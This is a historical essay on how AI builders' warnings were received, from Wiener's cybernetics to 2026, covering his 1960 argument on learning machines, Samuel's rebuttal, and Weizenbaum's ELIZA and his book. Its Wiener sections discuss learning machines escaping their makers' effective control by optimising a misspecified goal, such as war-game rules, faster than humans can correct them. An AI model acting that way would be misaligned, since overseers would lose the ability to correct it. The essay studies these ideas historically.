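# How the AI field has received warnings from its own builders, from cybernetics to 2026

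## What counts as a builder's warning, and what can happen to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and reasoning. Some of the people who designed those machines have warned about them, starting in the late 1940s, before the field had a name. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) traces the fear of advanced machines back to the writers Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920), and finds it among computer scientists from Alan Turing in 1951 onward. Colleagues, employers and governments have ignored some of these warnings, disputed others, turned a few into research programmes or policy, and sometimes punished the person who gave the warning.

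Nine episodes cover most of this history: Norbert Wiener on learning machines (1947–1964); Joseph Weizenbaum on what computers should not do (1976); warnings inside the expert-systems boom (1976–1987); computer scientists against military AI and missile defence (1983–1988); the slow rise of loss of control as a research subject (1951–2016); Google staff on military contracts and language models (2018–2025); Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the statements of 2023; departures from OpenAI (2024–2026); and lab employees who asked in late 2026 for a way to slow down. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues aims they did not intend.

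### Who is a builder

A builder is someone who designs, trains or directs work on AI systems, or who did so until shortly before speaking. The definition includes both chief executives of AI companies and junior engineers, although their stakes differ greatly. It excludes novelists, philosophers, journalists and scientists from other fields. Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote a sceptical survey of AI in 1973 that helped turn American military funding away from robotics. He does not count as a builder despite his influence, because he had no expertise in AI, as the American National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) points out.

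A builder gives a warning by naming a danger and asking other people to do something about it. Garber's (2017) *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review of a book by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, describes warnings similarly, as cases in which experts foresee dire consequences unless somebody takes specific actions. The danger can be smaller than a catastrophe. A researcher also gives a warning by telling colleagues that they are promising customers more than their programs can do.

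### Why an insider's word might count for more, or less

The usual argument for listening to insiders is that they know things outsiders cannot find out. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), outsiders learn most of what they know about developers' practices from the developers' own disclosures, whether voluntary or required. A whistleblower, meaning an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, can therefore reveal what no inspector would see. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this case by analogy with corporate wrongdoing, where whistleblowing has worked well because one side holds nearly all the information.

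The analogy to whistleblowers holds better for warnings about facts than for forecasts. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries. At least 90% were insiders, and at least 90% understood the general scope of the wrongdoing they reported, most often fraud or a safety violation. An investigator can check such claims. But many builders' warnings concern machines that nobody has made yet, and about those an insider can only make a better-informed guess than an outsider.

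A builder's expertise can also be too narrow to support the warning. Critch and Russell give the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Someone who had written one of those programs and understood it perfectly would have had no special insight into the danger. Much of what builders warn about (unemployment, war, the concentration of power) also depends on institutions they have never studied.

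The other argument for insiders is that they speak against their own interest. This is often plainly true of people who resign. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, recounts that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. The argument is much less clear for people who still run the company. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that within a fortnight in late spring 2026, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock listings. The slowdown they had in mind is a form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting, across companies and countries, how fast anyone develops the most capable AI.

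Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings work as advertising whether or not the speaker intends it, since a technology able to end civilisation can presumably also handle office email. Alexander replies that the speakers mean what they say. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the risk in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, and in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or higher. The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Alexander's evidence is about what the speakers believe, and a sincere warning can still raise a share price. Even when a speaker's sincerity is a reason to take the diagnosis seriously, their interest is a reason to scrutinise the remedy, especially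 if it would benefit their company.

A warning can also come from someone with a grievance. Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in 26 of their 30 cases and signs of a grudge in 10, so at least six cases showed both. A person with a grudge can still be right, but the evidence has to stand without relying on that person's character.

### Diagnosis, remedy and framing

A warning's diagnosis is the danger it identifies, and its remedy is what it proposes others do. The distinction comes from the sociology of protest. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) separate "diagnostic framing", which identifies a problem and who is to blame, from "prognostic framing", which proposes a solution. People who share a diagnosis often split over the remedy. Benford and Snow describe an American movement against the death penalty in which one wing wanted to abolish executions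 and the other worked to save individual clients.

The framing of a warning matters because it limits which remedies sound reasonable. Framing here means the kind of problem the warning presents, such as loss of control, military use, harm to particular groups, or overselling. Slower development looks like the natural answer if machines may escape control, but slowing work on the next model does little if an army already uses AI to choose targets. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this objection in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. She said that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today, and that military AI systems already help to kill people.

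A frightening warning can even undermine the remedy it proposes. Benford found that when activists in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, they came to feel less able to do anything about it and had to appeal to duty instead.

A warning can also get attention without leading to action. People can give it headlines, signatures, hearings and citations with little sacrifice, but to act on it, somebody has to give something up, such as a contract, a product, a lead over a rival or the freedom to decide alone. The March 2023 open letter calling for an immediate moratorium on more powerful AI systems drew enormous attention, but as Serazio observes, hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment followed.

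### Five receptions

This report sorts what happens to a warning into five categories. Each describes the behaviour of those able to act on the warning, usually an employer, a funder, a government or the rest of the profession.

- Ignored: they neither answer the warning nor change anything because of it.
- Disputed: they argue that the danger is unreal or exaggerated, or that the remedy would fail or cost too much.
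- Absorbed: they take up part of it, usually as a research subject, a term or a document, and leave out the remedy.
- Acted on: they adopt the remedy, or most of it, at some cost to themselves.
- Punished: they make the person who gave the warning pay, for instance through dismissal, lost funding, a lawsuit or public attack.

These outcomes can overlap. Suppose an engineer works for a company whose program ranks emergency calls by urgency. She discovers that it ranks callers with strong accents too low, and asks her managers to withdraw it from ambulance services until they have tested it on real recordings. The company sets up a team to study "caller fairness", publishes a page of principles and keeps selling the program. It also dismisses her for showing her results to a customer. The company has absorbed the warning and punished the engineer. It accepted her diagnosis enough to pay people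 to work on the problem, but it did not adopt her remedy.

Absorption is the easiest of the five to mistake for success. Roberts (2015), quoted in *Prognostic Framing*, makes the general point that people may accept that a condition is bad and still adopt a different solution from the one campaigners proposed. Punishment is a poor guide to whether a warning worked. Beri and Baker included only whistleblowers whose reports had some effect on the wrongdoing, and 57–67% of them still suffered retaliation.

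### Who paid, and who could have stopped it

Whoever funds a line of research can usually stop it, so the people a builder had to persuade have changed as the funders have changed.

In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The field grew partly out of war work. The National Research Council traces the American agencies that paid for computing research to a series of crises beginning with World War II, and military money continued to support electronics at MIT in the following decade. A military sponsor could end a project, a scientist could decline to work on it, and there was hardly any commercial market to consider.

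Early symbolic AI, in which programs reason by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules, began with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and companies such as IBM paid their own researchers to attend. The Air Force was already funding work at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and from 1962 the Pentagon's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided most of the national support. A few ARPA officials could therefore have stopped much of the research. Congress also had that power, and its Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Pentagon's basic research to work with "direct and apparent" military use. The National Research Council found that DARPA's money for the leading AI laboratories hardly fell afterward. The laboratories did face more demand for reports and tangible results.

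In the 1980s, expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists, attracted corporate customers and venture capital. Total federal spending on AI also rose, from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. DARPA had announced a Strategic Computing Program in 1983, with $1 billion planned over ten years and three military showpieces, including a driverless land vehicle. Customers and investors could now stop the work, as officials could, and many customers and investors did so when the products disappointed. The field calls such a collapse of funding and interest after broken promises an AI winter.

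Control moved further into companies with machine learning, in which programs derive their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Patents showed the change early. The United States issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, the vast majority to private firms. By the 2010s, internet companies such as Google were paying for much of the leading research out of their own revenue. Managers at these companies could stop a project, and the researchers could too, to a degree, because few other people had their skills.

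A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Investors fund the work, and both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Governments could stop the labs, but President Donald Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", according to ABC News, and a small federal agency evaluates only some of the companies' models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Because a lab can pause its own work but not its rivals', the builders of 2026 ask for pacing across the industry, whereas Wiener's generation could refuse a sponsor.

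### Which warnings survive for anyone to study

People remember a warning because its author was famous, because a scandal followed or because events seemed to bear it out. Nine remembered cases are therefore far from a random sample, and a success rate calculated from them would be misleading. Clarke and Eddy's book is an extreme example of this problem. Clarke, a former White House security official, told Big Think that they started with failed warnings, which they call "Cassandra events", and then looked for common factors. In a talk covered by MIT News, he named one as "first occurrence syndrome", the habit of discounting a disaster because it has never happened before. That seems right, but people with this habit would also discount a false warning of an unprecedented disaster, so a study of only failed warnings cannot show how often the habit misleads them.

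Warnings that succeed quietly are also missing from this history. An engineer who writes a memo and gets the change she asked for leaves almost no trace, though hers may be the most effective kind of warning.

One measure of how often warnings about technology are right comes from Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who went back to 31 public alarms about health from 1948 to 1971, using a list that someone else had compiled in the 1970s. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 proved valid and 13 did not, so a person who believed every alarm would have been wrong about two times in five. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and confirmed only four. Their figure can't be compared directly with Mazur's, because they counted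 only cases in which a government had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist, which leaves out false alarms that nobody acted on.

Mazur also found that whether an alarm was true was related to its source but not to how much publicity it received. Warnings that reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution held up more often than those from officials or campaigners. By that standard, a resignation letter on social media is weaker evidence than a routine paper from the same laboratory, even if far more people read the letter. This is only a tendency, drawn from warnings about chemicals and medicines, and it doesn't rule out warnings from outside such institutions. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, which did much to start the modern environmental movement, as a journalist and a citizen.

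Hindsight also distorts the record because people may have had good reasons to reject a warning at the time, such as thin evidence or a remedy worse than the risk. One of the four mistakes that Hansen and Tickner confirmed was the American response to swine flu in 1976, which caused some deaths and drew resources away from other threats. Clarke suggests that a person with a real warning will invite other experts to prove it wrong, and that they will fail. This test works for a claim about a dam or a bank's accounts, but not for one about a machine that nobody has built, because experts can't refute that claim even if it is false. Builders have warned about loss of control for longer than any other danger, and the outcome that would settle the argument has not yet occurred.

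## Norbert Wiener on learning machines, 1947–1964

Norbert Wiener came to the subject through his interest in anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. The guns tracked planes by radar, and he began to think that the same principle, feedback, could run a factory with hardly any workers. From 1947 until his death in 1964, he warned about where this might lead, addressing first fellow scientists, then trade unionists and managers, and finally anyone tempted to put a learning machine in charge of something important.

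### The missile letter

In 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener's reply to a guided-missile researcher at a large aircraft company who had asked for a copy of a paper Wiener wrote for the government during the war. Wiener (1947) refused to send it. He argued that, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He wrote that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain, and that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least with it. He also argued that guided missiles would kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and protect nobody at home. He did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

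The refusal did little to hinder the company, because the paper belonged to a government body and, as Wiener told his correspondent, he was free to ask there. Wiener called his refusal a formal protest, useful because it raised the question in public and let other scientists decide what they would do in his place. It could work as a remedy only if nearly everyone with the right skills joined in, which he did not expect. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) wrote that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, and that anyone who tried would only leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought the best scientists could do was to help a large public understand the work and to keep their own research to fields far from war, such as physiology. By 1960 he supposed that automatic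 machines, though not yet ones that learned, already had a part in push-button warfare.

### Automation and the unions

*Cybernetics* also warned about jobs. Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, so that no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the computer to devalue the brain in the same way, at least for simple and routine decisions, leaving the average person with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He took this warning to one or two senior people in the CIO, an American federation of trade unions, who listened sympathetically but took it no further. Wiener thought this was because union officials were experienced in disputes over pay but knew very little about the larger economic and technical questions.

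He tried again on 13 August 1949. In his letter to UAW President Walter Reuther (1949), the head of the American car workers' union, Wiener said that a leading industrial company had just asked him whether it should start making automatic control devices. He told Reuther he would have advised the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer and feed it readings from photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments. The computer would turn shafts that moved the machinery, and sensors would report the shafts' positions back to it so that it could correct them. Manufacturers could mass-produce such equipment and adapt it to almost any job, which would lead to a car assembly line without employees. Wiener guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced factories to replace the workers it drew away.

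Wiener had refused to advise the company, but he expected someone else to do so before long. He therefore offered the union two options and promised to help with either for free. It could get ahead of the corporations by helping to make the machines, and direct the profits to an organisation that served labour. Or it could try to suppress the idea completely, which he had described in *Cybernetics* as impossible. Either option would have required the union to use its own money or bargaining strength against a threat that most of its members could not yet see.

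Reuther's policy took neither form. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), he and other union leaders considered automation "more blessing than curse", since it would take over the dirtiest and dullest jobs and let workers move up to supervising machines. He bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace people. As factory jobs kept disappearing, he asked the federal government for job training and aid to distressed communities, and President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programmes included some of what he wanted. Reuther accepted part of Wiener's diagnosis, whether or not Wiener influenced him, but under his remedies employers and taxpayers would pay to help workers while corporations kept the machines.

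Managers were more willing to listen than the letter to Reuther might suggest. Around 1950 the Society for the Advancement of Management made Wiener guest of honour at a dinner in Manhattan. Time magazine reported that nobody there laughed at a warning that people had often dismissed as alarmist. A vice president of Remington Rand told the guests that his company's UNIVAC computer could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. He saw no cause for alarm, because people had always adopted new tools gradually. Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, was less sure. He estimated that machines could replace 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 workers, and expected about 7.5 million workers to lose their jobs within ten years. He wanted management and government only to be alert to the danger. By about 1955 some executives had lost patience with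 the subject. In Time's *Automation*, the steel executive Benjamin Fairless called such fears "vicious propaganda" and calculated that a 1955 car made with the tools of 1908 would cost well over $65,000.

In 1964, a group of 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists wrote an open letter to President Johnson. According to The American Interest, they blamed computer-controlled production for unemployment and inequality, and asked for a guaranteed national income so that everyone could share in the abundance this production would bring. A presidential commission disagreed in 1966. It had surveyed the country's 36 largest industries and found that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. The commission blamed unemployment on the government's failure to keep the economy growing. With the Vietnam War, unemployment fell to 3.4%, and the debate stopped almost at once.

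Wiener's forecast to Reuther was for ten to twenty years ahead, or 1959 to 1969, and it did not come true in that period. He had also expected war to bring mass unemployment. The war that came was much smaller than the one he feared, and it made labour scarce. His diagnosis in *Cybernetics* has held up better. After the recession of 1973–74, wage gains went mostly to workers at the top and bottom of the pay scale, while those in the middle, whose jobs machines could do more easily, lost ground. This pattern is fairly close to what Wiener wrote about routine decisions. The American Interest argues that by then hardly anyone was still discussing automation and that politicians found it easier to blame Japan.

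### The argument of 1960

Wiener gave his best-known warning in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the journal *Science* published the lecture in May 1960. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that machines might take control, and the statistician I. J. Good returned to the idea in 1965, but Wiener's argument also applies to machines much less intelligent than people.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone works out what it was doing. He accepted that people can probably understand any machine they make sooner or later. But he wanted readers to give up the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, and that its makers can therefore step in and change its course at any time. He compared the problem to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver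 sees the danger and stops.

His evidence came from checkers, especially a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. No computer of the time could calculate a game to its end, so the program gave each legal move a score and played the highest. The score added up several measures, such as the number of pieces, their mobility and the squares they commanded, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. A learning program stops from time to time to review its past games and adjust the weights to favour the positions that turned up in games it won.

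A small change in the weights can change which move the program chooses. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener gives example weights of 10, 3 and 2 for command, mobility and pieces, and alternative weights of 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move gains two units of command, while another gains one unit of command, one of mobility and two pieces. Under the 10:3:2 weights, the program chooses the first move, by 20 to 17. Under the 9:4:4 weights, it chooses the second, by 21 to 18. If the program learns the new weights, no programmer has chosen them or the resulting move.

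After 10 to 20 hours of practice, such a checkers program could beat the man who wrote it. Wiener concluded that learning machines had already escaped their makers' "completely effective control". He was interested in what would happen when people used the same technique for something serious, above all nuclear war. No machine could learn from a series of real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games, with some rule for deciding who had won. If that rule differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that counted as a win under the rule but destroyed the nation. Wiener also gave a peaceful example, in which the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

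Wiener argued that an owner who can switch the factory off may still not control it, because control takes information as well as power, and he may find out too late that he needed to act. He compared the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because his body doesn't tell him what position it is in. Wiener therefore held that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they must make certain beforehand that the goal they have given it is the one "which we really desire".

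Wiener had been working towards this rule for at least a decade. In 1949 the *New York Times* commissioned an essay from him, *The Machine Age*, and asked for a second draft, but published neither version. The essay lay in MIT's archives until an independent scholar found it in 2012. In it, Wiener predicted that machines would do what people asked of them, which might differ from what people should have asked, as Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts.

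The rule is hard to follow because people often cannot say what they want. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT on a related problem in pattern recognition. People often don't know the basis on which they classify things, yet a programmer has to specify one. A general trying to define victory for a machine would presumably have the same problem.

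Wiener did propose a remedy, in a single sentence near the start. He wrote that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. Following this advice would have meant holding back machines that their makers did not understand, with some loss to computer companies and the armed forces. But he did not say who should hold them back or how to measure understanding, so even a sympathetic official would not have known what to do next. He closed by asking scientists to imagine where their work might lead and to stop assuming that faster was better.

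### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. The core of his reply, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, rests on five premises.

- A machine is not a genie and does not work by magic. Wiener agreed. He told stories about genies because the magic in them is literal-minded, and a computer can be literal-minded without any magic.
- A machine has no will. This counts against the idea of machines that want to rule, and against a passage in which Wiener compared them to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. It does not help the owner of the bottle factory, whose machinery ruins him without wanting anything.
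- Nothing comes out that nobody has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Wiener had attacked this very belief in his opening. Samuel certainly put the learning procedure into his program, but he did not thereby know what it would produce.
- Any intentions a machine seems to have belong to its programmer, who either specified them in advance or specified the rules for deriving them. Wiener's danger lies in the derived ones. A factory told to maximise output will go on making bottles that nobody wants, and the programmer never intended that.
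- A machine can do nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel's own instructions included a way of changing the weights. He had told the program how to learn without telling it what it would learn.

Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Wiener took a third position, that a machine without a will can carry out a badly chosen instruction faster than anyone can correct it. Such a machine could bankrupt the bottle factory even if all five of Samuel's premises were true.

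In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener conceded that, in one sense, a designer builds in everything his machine does. But he argued that a designer who had foreseen all its habits could easily defeat it, and Samuel's checkers program beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again after some instruction and practice. The episode shows that a programmer may fail to foresee what his program will do, but not that he will fail to stop it, since Samuel could end a game whenever he liked.

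Samuel could have made a better objection, that nobody has to run a factory for six months without looking in the warehouse. By 1964 Wiener might have accepted much of this. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), he blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness" and said that if machines got the better of people, it would be suicide, not assassination. *God and Golem, Inc.* suggests that people may also want to pass responsibility for a terrible decision to a device that seems objective. The two men could agree that a machine has no will and still disagree about whether its owners would keep checking it.

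Samuel's employer, IBM, sold computers and had an obvious interest in calming the public. Newspapers had reported Wiener's warning under headlines such as "Machines That Think Held Evil", according to Freethink, and one then ran Samuel's reply as reassurance from IBM's experts. But Samuel seems to have meant what he said. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and predicted that it would reduce technological unemployment. He retired from IBM in 1966 and had not changed his mind by 1981, when he wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified.

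By then Samuel was arguing from experience, since computers had done a great deal of good and the predicted disasters had not arrived. This is reasonable evidence against the forecast about jobs, but weak evidence about learning machines in charge of factories or weapons, because few people had tried putting them in charge. Samuel noted that the automatic factory was "still not fully realized". He was commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, from 1952, which he preferred for its calmer tone. He quoted Wiener's view in that paper that the dangers of the machine came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will, so Wiener had already rejected the idea of a machine with a will eight years before Samuel set out to refute it.

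### Why AI's founders kept their distance

Wiener was eminent by 1964. He had kept his post at MIT and had just received the National Medal of Science at the White House. But the researchers who were starting to call their subject artificial intelligence did not regard him as one of them.

In a 1988 draft of his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays on the field, John McCarthy recalled that he chose the term "artificial intelligence" for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics concentrated too much on analog feedback, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him either, because he disagreed with Wiener's ideas. McCarthy also observed that Wiener, unlike the Dartmouth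 group, did not think of intelligence as something to program into a computer.

None of these reasons concerns the warnings. McCarthy chose the name several years before the *Science* article, and he was recalling that choice some three decades later. Still, the new name made it easier to treat Wiener as an outsider. Seymour Papert did so in a dispute with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had cited a generous remark by Wiener about chess programs as an example of the field's boasting. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert complained that Dreyfus had left out the qualifications Wiener attached to the remark, then added that this did not matter because Wiener "is not a leader in programmed Artificial Intelligence". Papert wanted to protect his colleagues' reputation for honesty, but an AI researcher could have used the same sentence to dismiss anything Wiener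 said about learning machines.

Computer scientists who discussed the danger tended to doubt anyone could halt the technology. U.S. News asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, whether it was time to stop. He compared computers to a river that people can channel with dams but cannot keep from the sea. Wiener agreed that nobody could undo the knowledge, but he insisted that people could still decide when to use it, as with a new weapon. He wanted military computers that would advise when not to push the button. Long after his death, people who worried about AI rediscovered his 1960 article. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, remarks on how closely parts of it match the forum's discussions of AI risk.

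## Joseph Weizenbaum on what computers should not do, 1976

Joseph Weizenbaum fled Nazi Germany with his parents in 1936, aged 13, and became a programmer in the United States. He helped General Electric automate bank cheque processing, then joined MIT in 1963. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not give some tasks to computers, even if computers can do them. Wiener had mostly worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal too fast for anyone to correct them, but Weizenbaum also objected to machines that do exactly what their owners want.

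### ELIZA and the people who talked to it

Weizenbaum reached this position partly because of ELIZA, a program he had written that let people type sentences in English and receive typed replies. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who follows the methods of Carl Rogers. Such therapists encourage patients to talk by restating what they say.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's method using the sentence "I am very unhappy these days". A foreigner who understood only "I am" could still seem sympathetic by asking "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" Similarly, ELIZA looked for a keyword, used a template to split the sentence into parts, and put some of those parts into a stock reply. It could turn any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X?", whatever X meant.

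Some refinements made ELIZA's replies look more perceptive than they were. Keywords had ranks, so in "I know everybody laughed at me" the word "everybody" ranked above "I", and ELIZA could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" It also stored some earlier statements to use when it found no keyword. In a conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types only "Bullies". ELIZA finds no keyword, so it uses the stored statement and replies with a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there.

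Weizenbaum made his chatbot a therapist because he needed a conversation in which one side could know nothing without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum said in 1984 that with ten more minutes' thought he might have come up with a bartender instead, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.

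Weizenbaum knew before he built ELIZA that programs could fool people. In a 1962 article about a board game, he suggested measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers it fooled by the time they took to catch on. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret machines, and cites a signed outline of experiments from Weizenbaum's archive at MIT. Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments. He had expected that once a program was explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", but with ELIZA this often didn't happen.

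In the book's introduction, which the blog post *more from point of inflection* (2021) reprints at length, Weizenbaum described three reactions to ELIZA that shocked him. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Other people believed that ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language, although he had tried to say in his paper that no general solution was possible. Some practising psychiatrists thought the program could grow into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy.

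Three psychiatrists had proposed something like this in 1966. In a passage quoted by eMHIC Global, a mental health organisation, they wrote that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". The human therapist would stay in charge but could treat more than one patient at a time. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on earlier work, was a leading advocate of such therapy. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session, which would appeal to anyone who couldn't afford a human one. Weizenbaum replied that a therapist has to share, at least in part, in the patient's experience of a problem. He wondered what psychiatrists thought they were doing with their own patients if they could mistake a parody of one interviewing technique for real therapy.

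### The argument of the book

Weizenbaum's central claim was that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them. His examples included legal and psychiatric judgments. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, an article about ELIZA, he accepted that computers could make such judgments and might sometimes get them right, but objected that they would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

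Bruce Buchanan, an AI researcher at Stanford, tried to turn the book into a short argument. As Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, set it out:

- It is wrong to cause anyone to be treated as less than a whole person.
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe.
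- It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems.

Weizenbaum's second premise was that a computer learns about the world in a different way from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns. He did not claim that machines cannot think. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed to a page of the book where he had written that he could see no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He had also written that it would be wrong to call something impossible for computers just because nobody yet knew how to do it. He would object even to a program that sentenced burglars exactly as a good judge would, because it would not understand what losing a year of one's life is like.

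Critics had some excuse for confusing Weizenbaum's moral argument with a claim about technical limits. He also asked whether human thought is entirely computable and answered no, as The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts. But his moral argument rests on computers' lack of a human life, and on the judgment that this matters even when their answers are correct. It doesn't require any limit on what computers can achieve.

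He also worried about responsibility. In 1972 he had written that when people defer to a computer, nobody is answerable any longer for "what the machine says", and nobody has a basis for challenging it. His example came from the Vietnam War, where he said officers with no idea what went on inside their computers let them, in effect, choose which hamlets to bomb.

The argument about military money applied to Weizenbaum's own work, since the Pentagon's research agency had helped to pay for ELIZA. He held that researchers share responsibility for what their sponsors do with the results. He singled out speech recognition research, saying that its chief sponsor regarded it as a long step toward "a fully automated battlefield". He also told a story, summarised in University of St Andrews lecture slides on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing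 of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative.

Weizenbaum asked scientists to learn to say "No!", as Wiener had to the missile researcher in 1947. He wanted them to refuse projects that "represent an attack on life itself", projects that replace respect, understanding and love between people, and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. Researchers who refused would have lost grants and careers, and some patients would have lost access to cheap treatment.

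### What the reviewers accepted and disputed

Reviews came quickly, several from people whose work the book criticised. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, titled his review "An Unreasonable Book". Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford who worked with AI researchers, sent a review to the *New York Times*. Benjamin Kuipers, a young AI researcher at MIT, also published his reactions.

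McCarthy conceded the least. He listed what he took to be the book's five main points, the first of which was that nobody could make computers reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum's quotations show that this was a misreading, and McCarthy seems to have changed his mind. In a shorter review for physicists in January 1977, he wrote that Weizenbaum's point was moral and that Weizenbaum explicitly put no limit on the problems computers might solve, except those that required understanding humans.

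Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, objected to a different claim, that machines would never significantly match human creative imagination. He called this a statement of faith that could not yet be criticized scientifically. He also thought it could do harm, because a similar belief, that nobody could explain cell reproduction in chemical terms, had delayed the discovery of DNA's structure. This is a good reply to the book's philosophy, but it doesn't refute the moral argument, which Lederberg partly accepted. He found it persuasive that compassion and judgment need a lifetime's experience of being human, including "having shared love", and he agreed that this would reserve many realms for people.

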